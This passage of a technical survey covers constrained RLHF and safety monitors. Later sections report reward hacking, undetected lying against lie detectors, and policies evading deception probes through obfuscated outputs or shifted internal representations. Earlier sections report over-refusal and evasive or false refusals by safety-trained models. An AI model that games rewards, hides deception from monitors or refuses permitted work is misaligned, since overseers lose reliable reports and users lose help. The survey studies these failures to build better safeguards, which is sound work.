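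| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. This result supports the method much more strongly than the theorem does. However, 8.5% of the best policy's answers were still unsafe, and the cost model's training data included prompts modelled on JailbreakBench, which may have made this test easier than an unfamiliar one.

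### Meeting the limit by refusing

A policy can usually satisfy a cost limit by declining every request. The cost model does not penalize refusals, so only the reward for helpfulness discourages this. When Dai and colleagues replaced the adjustable multiplier with fixed weights on cost, weights of 5 or more reduced helpfulness as well as harm. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, raising the penalty to λ = 30 moved every plotted answer, including those to jailbreak prompts, into the region that its cost model classifies as safe, but many of these answers had low rewards.

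An evasive answer can satisfy the limit as well as a refusal can. When a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a basic lock, the policy trained with the new cost model replied that nobody can do it without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. When asked how to launder money through a business, it replied that this is impossible because it is illegal. The paper correctly counts both answers as safe, but the first doesn't help the novelist and the second is false.

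Researchers measure over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, with tests such as XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Human reviewers found that the Safe RLHF policy handled 221 of them correctly and the newer policy 225, so each failed on about one in ten.

Other kinds of safety training can cause more over-refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) measured over-refusal in small open models after several methods, counting indirect refusals as well as direct ones. Depending on the method, the rates ranged from 16.5% to 39.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 17% to 51% for Llama 2 7B. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, since a model can easily improve on one measure by getting worse on the other.

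Part of the explanation resembles the keyword problem in cost models. Safety training often pairs harmful requests with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the model learns to refuse in response to all the wording those requests share, including the harmless parts. For example, if many harmful requests begin with "Give me a step-by-step guide", that phrase alone may trigger a refusal.

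*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) examines how over-refusal develops during training. It measures how much a training step on one prompt changes the model's response to another, and finds a strong effect between toxic prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. Learning to refuse the toxic prompts therefore makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless ones, and over-refusal appears early in training. Better labels may not be enough to prevent it, since *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can refuse harmless requests even after training on correct labels, and that existing methods do little to explain why.

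### Predicted cost and true harm during training

The most direct test of whether a policy is exploiting its cost model would be to have people judge samples of its answers throughout training and compare their judgements with the predicted cost. Few published experiments come close to this. Dai and colleagues collected human judgements after training rounds but not during them, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports human judgements only for finished policies.

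Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tracked both sides during training, but used a simple scoring rule instead of a learned cost model. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The rule checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A larger AI model that was not involved in the training judged the answers.

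For the smallest model, which has two billion parameters, the reward kept rising while the judged quality fell to about one point below its starting level on a ten-point scale. The judge classified 42.6% of the final answers as reward hacking, and 48.1% when the data included ambiguous requests. Hacking was more common among the answers whose reward had risen than among all answers, as we would expect if training selects for the rule's errors.

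A larger model helped, but with 32 billion parameters the hacking rate was still 18.3%, and 54.9% of answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. A better rule helped more. Adding a check for keywords from a reference answer to the reward lowered the smallest model's hacking rate to 25.5% and raised its average quality above the starting level.

Yao and colleagues then added a reward for mentioning things visible in the image, which they also checked by keyword. Hacking increased at every model size, because a policy could earn the reward by naming objects without using them to reach its answer. In a separate task about charts, an AI judge checked the visual evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that adding an unreliable safety check can make a proxy easier to exploit.

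*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in small grid-based games where the reward shown to the model omits a hidden safety goal. Reinforcement learning reliably raised this reward, but performance on the hidden goal didn't improve and sometimes got worse. Neither experiment used a cost model trained on human judgements of harm, so there are still few measurements of how quickly such a model loses accuracy within a single training run.

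## Lagrangian constraints and the harm that an average limit permits

Safe RLHF, like many methods for training robots, limits average cost with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost. Training has to find the right weight while the policy is still changing. Even with the right weight, a limit on the average lets very safe answers offset harmful ones.

### How training finds the price

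Let J_R(π) be the average reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its average cost and d the limit. The constrained problem is:

maximize J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The Lagrangian combines the reward and the constraint into one quantity:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between changing the policy to raise L and updating the multiplier λ with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

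The price rises while the policy's cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, but never drops below zero.

Suppose a chatbot has a single setting x, the amount of detail in its answers. Its average reward is 8x − x², its average cost is x, and the limit on average cost is 2. The limit lowers the best setting from x = 4 to x = 2 and the reward from 16 to 12. With a multiplier of λ, the Lagrangian is highest at x = 4 − λ/2, so the right multiplier is 4. The table shows what happens with three step sizes if training finds the best x for the current λ before each update to λ.

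| Updates | Price (η = 1) | Cost (η = 1) | Price (η = 3) | Cost (η = 3) | Price (η = 4) | Cost (η = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 8 | 0 |

With η = 1, the multiplier approaches 4 from below, and every policy along the way exceeds the limit. With η = 3, the cost oscillates around the limit by smaller and smaller amounts. With η = 4, the multiplier alternates between 0 and 8 forever. The average cost over those four policies equals the limit of 2, although half of them have twice that cost.

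*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) proves a general version of this. Over K updates, the average excess over the limit is at most the total rise in the Lagrange multiplier divided by ηK. If the multiplier stays bounded, the long-run average meets the limit. But this average is over all the policies produced during training, and the one a developer releases may exceed the limit.

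### Why the best policy sits on the limit

The chatbot's best permitted setting uses up the whole cost limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is typical. If every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the limit d, then every policy that earns the most reward within the limit has a cost of exactly d.

The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the best permitted policy has a cost of 1 under a limit of 2, while the best unrestricted policy has a cost of 4 and earns more. A system that follows the unrestricted policy in a third of runs and the permitted one in the rest has an average cost of 2 and earns more than the permitted policy, so that policy wasn't the best permitted one. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. It carries over to a neural network if the network can represent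 a policy as good as the best one overall.

Optimization tends to use up any slack below the limit. If the cost model understates the selected policy's average cost by 0.5, a predicted cost of 2 means a true cost of 2.5.

In experiments, policies also end up close to the limit. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) trained simulated robots on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. With PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that uses a multiplier, the final average cost was within 3 of the limit on eight tasks, and it exceeded the limit on four of the nine.

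Learned costs do err in the dangerous direction, by being too low. Shmueli and Shperberg train teams of simulated agents mostly inside a learned model of their environment, which also predicts cost. In 17 of 18 runs, the predicted cost was lower than the real one. On one robot task with a cost limit of 25, predictions over 14-step stretches were about 35% below the real cost. If the same gap held for whole episodes, a policy with a predicted cost of 25 would have a real cost of about 38. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore set the multiplier from the measured cost of real episodes and use predicted costs only to train the policy.

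### Delay and overshoot

In practice, the policy also takes time to respond to changes in the multiplier. Belouadah and colleagues describe a policy that behaves unsafely while the multiplier is still small, then becomes too cautious once it is large. In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's robot tasks, also with a limit of 25, the average cost was zero after 100,000 steps, 53 after 700,000 and 83 after 800,000. It then fell to 17 by one million steps, so a check only at the end of training would have missed the violations.

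Shmueli and Shperberg compared several rules for setting the Lagrange multiplier in a simulated battle between two teams of eight soldiers. The constrained quantity was the number of soldiers the learning team lost, plus any survivors if the battle ended with enemies still alive. The limit was zero, and no rule met it.

| How the price was set | Final price | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
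| No price | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Adjusted from predicted cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Adjusted from measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| PID control | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

PID control sets the Lagrange multiplier from the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest change, so it reacts faster than the ordinary update, but here it reacted too strongly. When the multiplier was 5 or more, the agents avoided fighting until time ran out, and every survivor then counted as a cost. A multiplier that is too high can therefore increase the cost it is meant to reduce, especially before the policy has learned the task. Using measured cost gave slightly better results than using predicted cost, but with three runs per rule, the difference is within the variation between runs.

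The fixed multiplier of 1 also did well on a robot task with a strict cost limit of 5. All six runs met the limit, while the adjusted multiplier rose too slowly and ended with a cost 3.6 times the limit. The rewards were about the same. With a looser limit of 25, the adjusted multiplier met the limit, and the fixed multiplier gave up 10% to 25% of the reward because it doesn't respond to the limit.

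Belouadah and colleagues keep the adjustable multiplier but add a temporary penalty whenever the cost is over the limit. The penalty is proportional to the excess and smaller where the cost changes steeply with the policy's parameters, because a strong correction there could overshoot. The penalty disappears once the policy is back within the limit, so the best solution stays the same. With this method, the final average cost was below 25 on all nine tasks. On one task, however, another method that met the limit earned 43% more reward.

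### Safety compensation

Even with a stable multiplier, the constraint limits only the average cost. Suppose a cost model scores a chatbot's answers to two prompts at −3 and +3, where a positive score means harmful. The average is zero, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero even though one of its answers is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

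Averaging is especially misleading here because the scores don't measure amounts of harm. In Safe RLHF's cost model, the logistic function of an answer's score is roughly the probability that an annotator would label the answer unsafe. One answer with a score of −10 can offset five answers with scores of +2, each of which has about an 88% chance of being labeled unsafe. Lowering a safe answer's score from −3 to −10 reduces that chance by only about five percentage points, but it lets another answer's score rise by 7 without changing the average.

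Peng and colleagues instead use a rectified penalty, which replaces each negative score with zero before averaging. The scores −3 and +3 become 0 and 3, which average 1.5, so the negative score no longer offsets the harmful answer's positive score. The rectified average is zero only if no answer has a positive score, so limiting it to zero limits every answer separately.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also rectifies its penalty, but only after averaging the costs. Costs of −3 and +3 would average to zero, so there would be no penalty. The paper argues that a limit on every answer would make training brittle, because the single worst answer would dominate it.

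Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), trains only on the reward for answers that the cost model scores at zero or less. For the others, it trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, scaled down so that a large λ doesn't dominate the batch. λ rises in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls because rectified cost can't be negative.

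One experiment started from Alpaca-7B and used prompts on which the model's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Because the limit was already met, Safe RLHF put little pressure on the model to give fewer unsafe answers. At the end of training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe by the cost model's scores, compared with only a few under RePO.

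They also compared finished models. SACPO, another method with an average limit, trains directly on preference pairs, first for either helpfulness or safety and then for the other. The reward column shows the change from the starting model.

| Starting model | Method | Reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
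| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's results on Alpaca-7B show that a model can meet an average limit and still give unsafe answers. The average cost was 12.5 points below the limit, yet the cost model itself rated 9.4% of the answers unsafe. The result also shows that, in practice, training doesn't always end at the limit, where an exact optimum would be.

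RePO did best on safety according to both the cost model and GPT-4o. The cost model was also used in training, so GPT-4o's ratings are more informative. GPT-4o still judged 28% of the answers from Alpaca-7B trained with RePO unsafe, while the cost model judged 4% unsafe. We can't attribute that gap to RePO exploiting the cost model, because GPT-4o mostly rated answers to different and deliberately difficult prompts, and there was already a gap of 20 percentage points before training.

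Peng and colleagues' comparison of RePO with Safe RLHF varied more than rectification, although they treat it as a test of rectification alone. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a published Safe RLHF model that they hadn't trained themselves. For Llama, they trained RePO's policy with a learning rate two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's.

Any policy that keeps every answer within the limit also meets the average limit, so the best possible reward under a per-answer limit can't be higher than under an average limit. RePO's advantage in reward over Safe RLHF must therefore come from how the two methods trained their policies, and the experiment doesn't measure how much a per-answer limit lowers the achievable reward. False alarms probably lower it, because RePO penalizes any harmless answer that the cost model wrongly gives a positive score, however safe the other answers are.

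### When the cost model misses a harm

A rectified penalty applies only to harm that the cost model detects. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example in which a missed harm makes the multiplier ineffective even though training measures the true cost. Under a cost limit of 0, a policy chooses between a safe action, whose reward and true cost are both 0, and an unsafe action, whose reward and true cost are both 1. The unsafe event was too rare to appear in the cost model's data, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions.

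With a Lagrange multiplier of λ, the safe action scores 0 − λ·0 and the unsafe one scores 1 − λ·0, so the policy picks the unsafe action whatever the value of λ. Each measurement of the true cost shows a violation and raises λ by η. With η = 0.1, λ is 10 after 100 updates and 100 after 1,000, but the policy never changes, because it learns which action to avoid only from the cost model, which assigns both actions a cost of 0.

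By contrast, adjusting the multiplier λ based on measured cost can correct an error of scale. If the cost model halves every cost in the chatbot example, λ settles at 8 instead of 4 and the chatbot still ends at x = 2. But if the cost model ranks actions wrongly, raising λ can make the problem worse. Suppose the model predicts a cost of 0.01 for the safe action and 0 for the unsafe one. The unsafe action's advantage is then 1 + 0.01λ, so each increase in λ makes the policy prefer it more strongly.

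A multiplier that keeps rising while the measured cost stays the same is at least a useful warning, and a developer could stop training when this happens. Safe RLHF doesn't provide this warning because it sets the multiplier from the cost model's scores. In the two-action example, the predicted cost would be zero, so the constraint would appear to hold and the multiplier would never rise.

### Limits on the worst cases

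For robots and financial systems, the main worry is often a rare run with a very high total cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, compare three limits that address it. Each involves a cost limit ℓ and a small probability ε:

- A value-at-risk limit requires that at most a share ε of runs cost more than ℓ.
- A conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) limit requires that the worst share ε of runs cost no more than ℓ on average.
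- A Cantelli limit uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, and requires that μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) be no more than ℓ.

The third limit comes from Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution, the probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by t or more is at most σ²/(σ² + t²). With ε = 2%, the average cost therefore has to be seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough, but no formula that uses only the mean and standard deviation can be less strict and still hold for every distribution. For example, if 98% of runs cost 28.6 and 2% cost 100, the mean is 30, the standard deviation is 10, and the worst runs are exactly seven standard deviations above the mean.

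Suppose ℓ is 100, ε is 2%, and 99 of every 100 runs cost 10. If the remaining run costs 200, the average is only 11.9. The value-at-risk limit holds because just 1% of runs cost more than 100, and it would hold however much the remaining run cost. The CVaR limit fails, since the worst 2% of runs cost 105 on average. If the remaining run costs 150, the average for the worst 2% falls to 80 and the CVaR limit holds, but the Cantelli limit still fails, with a value of 109. Any policy that meets the Cantelli limit also meets the CVaR limit, and any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the value-at-risk limit.

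Tangri and Calliess tested methods based on each limit in three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a walking robot had to save battery power. In PointGoal, a robot had to reach a target while avoiding hazards. In IcyLake, an agent had to cross a frozen lake without stepping on icy tiles. They trained each method 30 times, aiming for at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit.

| Task | Limit | Episodes over the cost limit | Training runs that met the 2% aim | Reward |
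|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | None | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| EcoAnt | Value-at-risk | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Cantelli | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | None | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| PointGoal | Value-at-risk | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Cantelli | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | None | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| IcyLake | Value-at-risk | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
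| IcyLake | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | Cantelli | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

The Cantelli method was the most reliable overall, but it earned 28% to 38% less than the CVaR method shown here. On PointGoal, the CVaR method met the aim just as often and earned more. (A second CVaR method was less reliable on two of the three tasks.)

In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every policy trained with the Cantelli limit ended up breaking that limit, so Cantelli's inequality didn't guarantee the 2% target for any of them. Most met the target anyway, because their costs were less extreme than the worst distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The costs were still far from normally distributed. In EcoAnt, the average was typically about six standard deviations below the cost limit. A normal distribution would put roughly one episode in a billion over the cost limit, but the real rate was about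 two million times higher.

The Cantelli limit is also easier to estimate when most runs have some cost. With 1,000 runs and ε = 2%, a CVaR estimate depends on about 20 runs, while the mean and standard deviation use all 1,000. This advantage disappears if harm is rare. If 990 of the runs have no cost, the other ten determine the mean and standard deviation too. And if a learned model supplies the costs, all three limits apply to its predictions, so none of them, including those that depend on the tail, accounts for a harm that the model never predicts.

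### Limits on a proxy reward

Constraints can also keep a proxy reward within the range where it is informative. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots whose reward combined several scores. Answers improved as a score rose to a certain value, then got worse as training raised it further.

Their method sets a threshold for each score at that point and uses Lagrange multipliers to keep training from pushing the score past it. The multipliers also act as weights that change during training, so a score loses influence when it reaches its threshold. The pull toward a limit does less harm here because the proxy works best at that limit. But finding the thresholds requires a separate measure of quality, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that the thresholds shift when the scores are correlated, so those measured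 for each score alone can be wrong for the combination.

If developers know how a policy might cheat, they can penalize the cheating directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. A cleaning robot can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. Its proxy reward is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin. Trained on the proxy, the robot covered two cells, delivered nothing, and scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor.

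Osei then applied a fixed penalty of 2 for each covered cell and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. The retrained robot reached the same sensor score without covering anything, and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt.

Every piece of dirt that leaves the sensor's view has either reached the bin, gone under a rug or stayed in the robot's hands. The increase in the proxy reward therefore equals the true reward plus the number of charged events. If a hard limit allowed at most K charged events, the true reward would be at least the increase in the proxy reward minus K. Osei proves this but didn't train a robot with a hard limit.

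The retrained robot's proxy reward increased by 3, from two deliveries and one charged event. The robot covered nothing, so that event must have been a piece of dirt it picked up and never delivered, although the paper describes the final policy as free of such behaviour. The accounts for the two robots also don't quite match, since both started from the same layout and reached the same sensor score, but the paper gives an increase of 2 for the first and 3 for the second.

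The fix relied heavily on prior knowledge. Osei knew both loopholes in advance and defined the cost to cover them. The robot also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its true performance fell back toward that of the unconstrained robot despite the penalty on cheating. Osei trained and tested the robots on a single layout. If the robot could also block the sensor, it could raise the proxy reward without cleaning anything or adding to the cost, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

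## Safety classifiers and monitors used as training penalties

Developers of language models seldom know every loophole in advance, but they can train a classifier to detect bad behaviour, or have another language model judge it, and lower the reward for any output that this monitor flags. Training then produces fewer flagged outputs, either because the behaviour has become rarer or because the monitor no longer detects it.

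### Detoxification in 2021

An early example is *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, which tested three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic: removing toxic documents from its training data, using a classifier to pick the least toxic of up to four samples, and steering the model's internal activity away from toxic text during generation. Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, scored the results. With all three methods combined, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic fell from 44% to 1% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts.

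Human raters also found the text less toxic, so the methods had reduced actual toxicity. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless, so lowering the score further would mostly have suppressed harmless text. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

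The strictest data filter kept 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened most for texts about and by marginalized groups, such as sentences about Hispanic Americans and tweets in African-American English. Perspective API still flagged continuations as toxic more often for prompts in that dialect than for prompts in white-aligned English (22% versus 14%), but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both.

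Filtering outputs can do similar damage while barely raising the average prediction loss per token, the usual measure of quality. If a filter passes any text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most −(ln ε)/n per token. For ε = 1% and texts of 100 tokens, the increase is at most 0.046 per token, even if the filter blocks 99% of texts about women.

### When honesty should pay

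Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a lie detector still works under the stronger pressure of reinforcement learning. They assumed that ordinary raters prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them, while more expensive raters always recognize a lie. The detector was a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. They trained it on 5% of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. When the probe flagged an answer, an expensive rater checked it.

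An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie earned −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie earns on average:

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This is less than 1 when p is greater than one third. False alarms don't affect the threshold, because the expensive rater corrects them. At a detection rate of 70%, a lie earns −0.1 on average, so training should strongly favor honesty.

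The calculation assumes that the detection rate stays the same whatever the model learns. But if the policy shifts to kinds of lies the detector misses, it earns 2 for every lie, and the 70% figure no longer applies.

Cundy and Gleave used these rewards to simulate raters' choices between pairs of answers, instead of training on the rewards directly. In the simulated choices, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie beats it 12%. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its formula gives 12%.) A reward model that learned from such choices and couldn't distinguish the two kinds of lie would favour the truth at detection rates above 38%, so the threshold hardly changes.

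### Detection rate, exploration and KL strength

They compared two training methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is on-policy, meaning that the current model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Direct Preference Optimization is off-policy, because it learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. An AI judge, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time, then counted the lies. Three of the trained policies gave these results:

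| Training method | Lies detected during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

With on-policy training, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detection rate fell below about 70% to 75%, which is roughly twice the threshold of one third. With off-policy training, the share of lies stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates and rose only gradually as detection got worse.

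Exploration is the likely reason. An on-policy method scores many of the model's own attempts, so it can find lies that earn a high reward. The off-policy method had only one fixed pair per prompt, and its results looked more like a copy of the raters' average preferences. Its model seems to have stayed mostly honest because the method searched less, and a more effective search of the same data might have found the detector's errors. A more powerful reward model, trained to predict the exact rewards, generally increased deception at a given detection rate.

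Limiting drift from the reference policy mattered most when the detector was weak. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong KL penalty brought deception close to zero, while with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At about 90% detection, the penalty's strength mattered much less. The models had already been trained to be honest before the experiment, so the KL penalty helped preserve honest behaviour.

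Using a stricter threshold, which raised the detector's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, increased detection from about 68% to 91%, and each false alarm required only one more check. A stricter threshold would also have helped after training. Nearly all answers from the most deceptive policy in the table scored below the threshold used during labelling, but many scored well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught many of them while raising more false alarms.

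The experiments used one dataset, in which a lie meant an answer that directly contradicted information in the prompt. Models with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

### Evading a probe through outputs or representations

That experiment rewarded lying by design. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic coding task, where models learn to cheat because a program can pass its tests without solving the problem. They then penalized cheating with a deception probe and classified the outcomes. Some policies stayed honest. Others produced deceptive text that the probe misjudged (an "obfuscated policy"). In a third group, the model's internal representations changed so that deceptive text no longer triggered the probe ("obfuscated activations").

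According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the penalty encourages only obfuscated policies, while representations drift during reinforcement learning with or without a penalty. They show that theory predicts this for policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. These methods treat each answer's score as a fixed number and make high-scoring answers more probable. They don't calculate how changing the model's internal activity would change the score of the same answer, so they can't directly reward such a change.

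The conference version of *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that a strong enough penalty combined with a strong enough KL limit reliably produced honest policies. A plausible explanation is that the penalty removes the gain from detected cheating, while the KL limit discourages the policy from moving to unusual outputs that the probe misjudges.

The KL limit may not always help, though. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. The reasoning the model wrote before answering matched what it then did only in the run without a KL penalty. Two runs are too few to establish the cause, but they suggest that a KL limit can preserve innocent-looking reasoning while the behaviour changes.

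### Ten runs in each of three environments

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide the most detailed evidence on how to design such penalties. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, in three environments with a loophole in the reward:

- In the coding environment, a program earns 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling, but it can also bypass the tests.
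- In the medical chat environment, an answer earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer. If it doesn't, it can still earn 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion.
- In the biography environment, the reward gives detail twice the weight of accuracy or writing quality, so adding invented facts can raise the total.

They ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. One monitor was a probe trained on examples of deception, sycophancy or invented facts from other sources. The other was a judge, a much larger language model that read each answer and scored it for reward hacking. The trained model wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the results apply only to monitors of answers and internal activity.

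With a simple penalty, most runs in the coding environment still ended in reward hacking. Policies trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and policies trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than policies trained without the loophole.

### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

To separate a monitor's accuracy from its weaknesses, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and reversing a fixed share of them at random. A policy can't learn to exploit these errors because they follow no pattern. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented hacking and preserved performance at least as well as the real ones, even though the real ones had been equally or more accurate before training.

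The rewards determine how accurate a monitor with random errors must be to make hacking less rewarding than honest attempts. A successful hack earns 3.5 points. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it earns 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points on average. With a penalty of 3, a detection rate p and a false-alarm rate f, the averages become 3.5 − 3p for a hack and 1.55 − 3f for an honest attempt. The honest attempt therefore earns more only if p − f is greater than 0.65.

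With a 90% accurate monitor, p − f is 0.8, and honesty earns 1.25 against 0.8 for hacking. With a 70% accurate monitor, p − f is only 0.4. Hacking then earns much less than it would without a monitor, but still more than honesty (1.4 against 0.65), even though the monitor's errors are random.

By the same calculation, the coding probe was too weak from the start. The paper reports a detection rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 9.6%, a difference of 0.41. If those rates apply to the answers produced during training, hacking would have earned more reward than an honest attempt even if the policy had never adapted to the probe. A stricter threshold raised detection to 88% but false alarms to 40%, so the difference was still only 0.48. Every false alarm here lowers the reward for an honest attempt, whereas in Cundy and Gleave's experiment a person corrected the false alarms, so a stricter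 threshold did not penalize honest answers.

However, the policies did adapt. In every run with a probe penalty, hacking first spread through answers that the probe already misclassified. Once hacking was common, the representations also drifted, and the probe gave the same text a lower score than it had given based on the original model's activations. A developer who examined only the final policy would see both effects but could miss which came first.

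Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary penalty can cause representations to change, contrary to *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Their later filtering experiment supports this, because policies there learned to hack without any such change, which should have appeared if reinforcement learning alone caused it. Wong and colleagues consider changed representations the more worrying kind of evasion, since other tools that read the model's internal activity might also stop working.

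They also trained a probe on hacks from three earlier unmonitored coding runs. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, no hacking broke out and the representations didn't drift. When they changed the data order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the representations drifted about as much as they had with the original probe. A low hacking rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitor still works. Doing a full run first to train a probe, then repeating it with the probe, would also be too expensive for most large models.

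### How strong should the penalty be?

In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for applying it, and whether it was all-or-nothing or proportional to the monitor's score. They compared the settings by the average ratio of the penalty to the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps. Where this ratio was higher, fewer runs ended in hacking (correlation −0.65), but probe scores drifted further downward (−0.24).

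With a light penalty, hacking still increased reward, so policies hacked without needing to evade the monitor. A heavy penalty could dominate training. With a proportional penalty at twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers, and the policies' representations in those runs changed to evade the probe. A penalty can therefore be too strong even when the monitor is accurate, because the policy may get more reward by avoiding the penalty than by doing the task.

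Filtering, a gentler option than a penalty, removes flagged answers from the training batch, so they neither raise nor lower the probability of similar answers. With probes, filtering eliminated the drift in representations. But hacks that the probe missed still received full reward, so the model still learned to hack in some runs. With judges, filtering had no advantage over a penalty.

Four language models were about equally accurate as judges before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy as the policy adapted. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B, the original judge. Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training.

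Using easier problems also reduced hacking. All unmonitored runs learned to hack on the standard coding problems, but only 60% did on an easier set, and those began about 70 steps later on average. This may be because honest attempts earn more reward on easier problems. If they succeed 50% of the time instead of 35%, their average reward rises from 1.55 to 2, and a monitor needs a p − f of only 0.5 to make honesty more rewarding than hacking.

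### Results after the redesign

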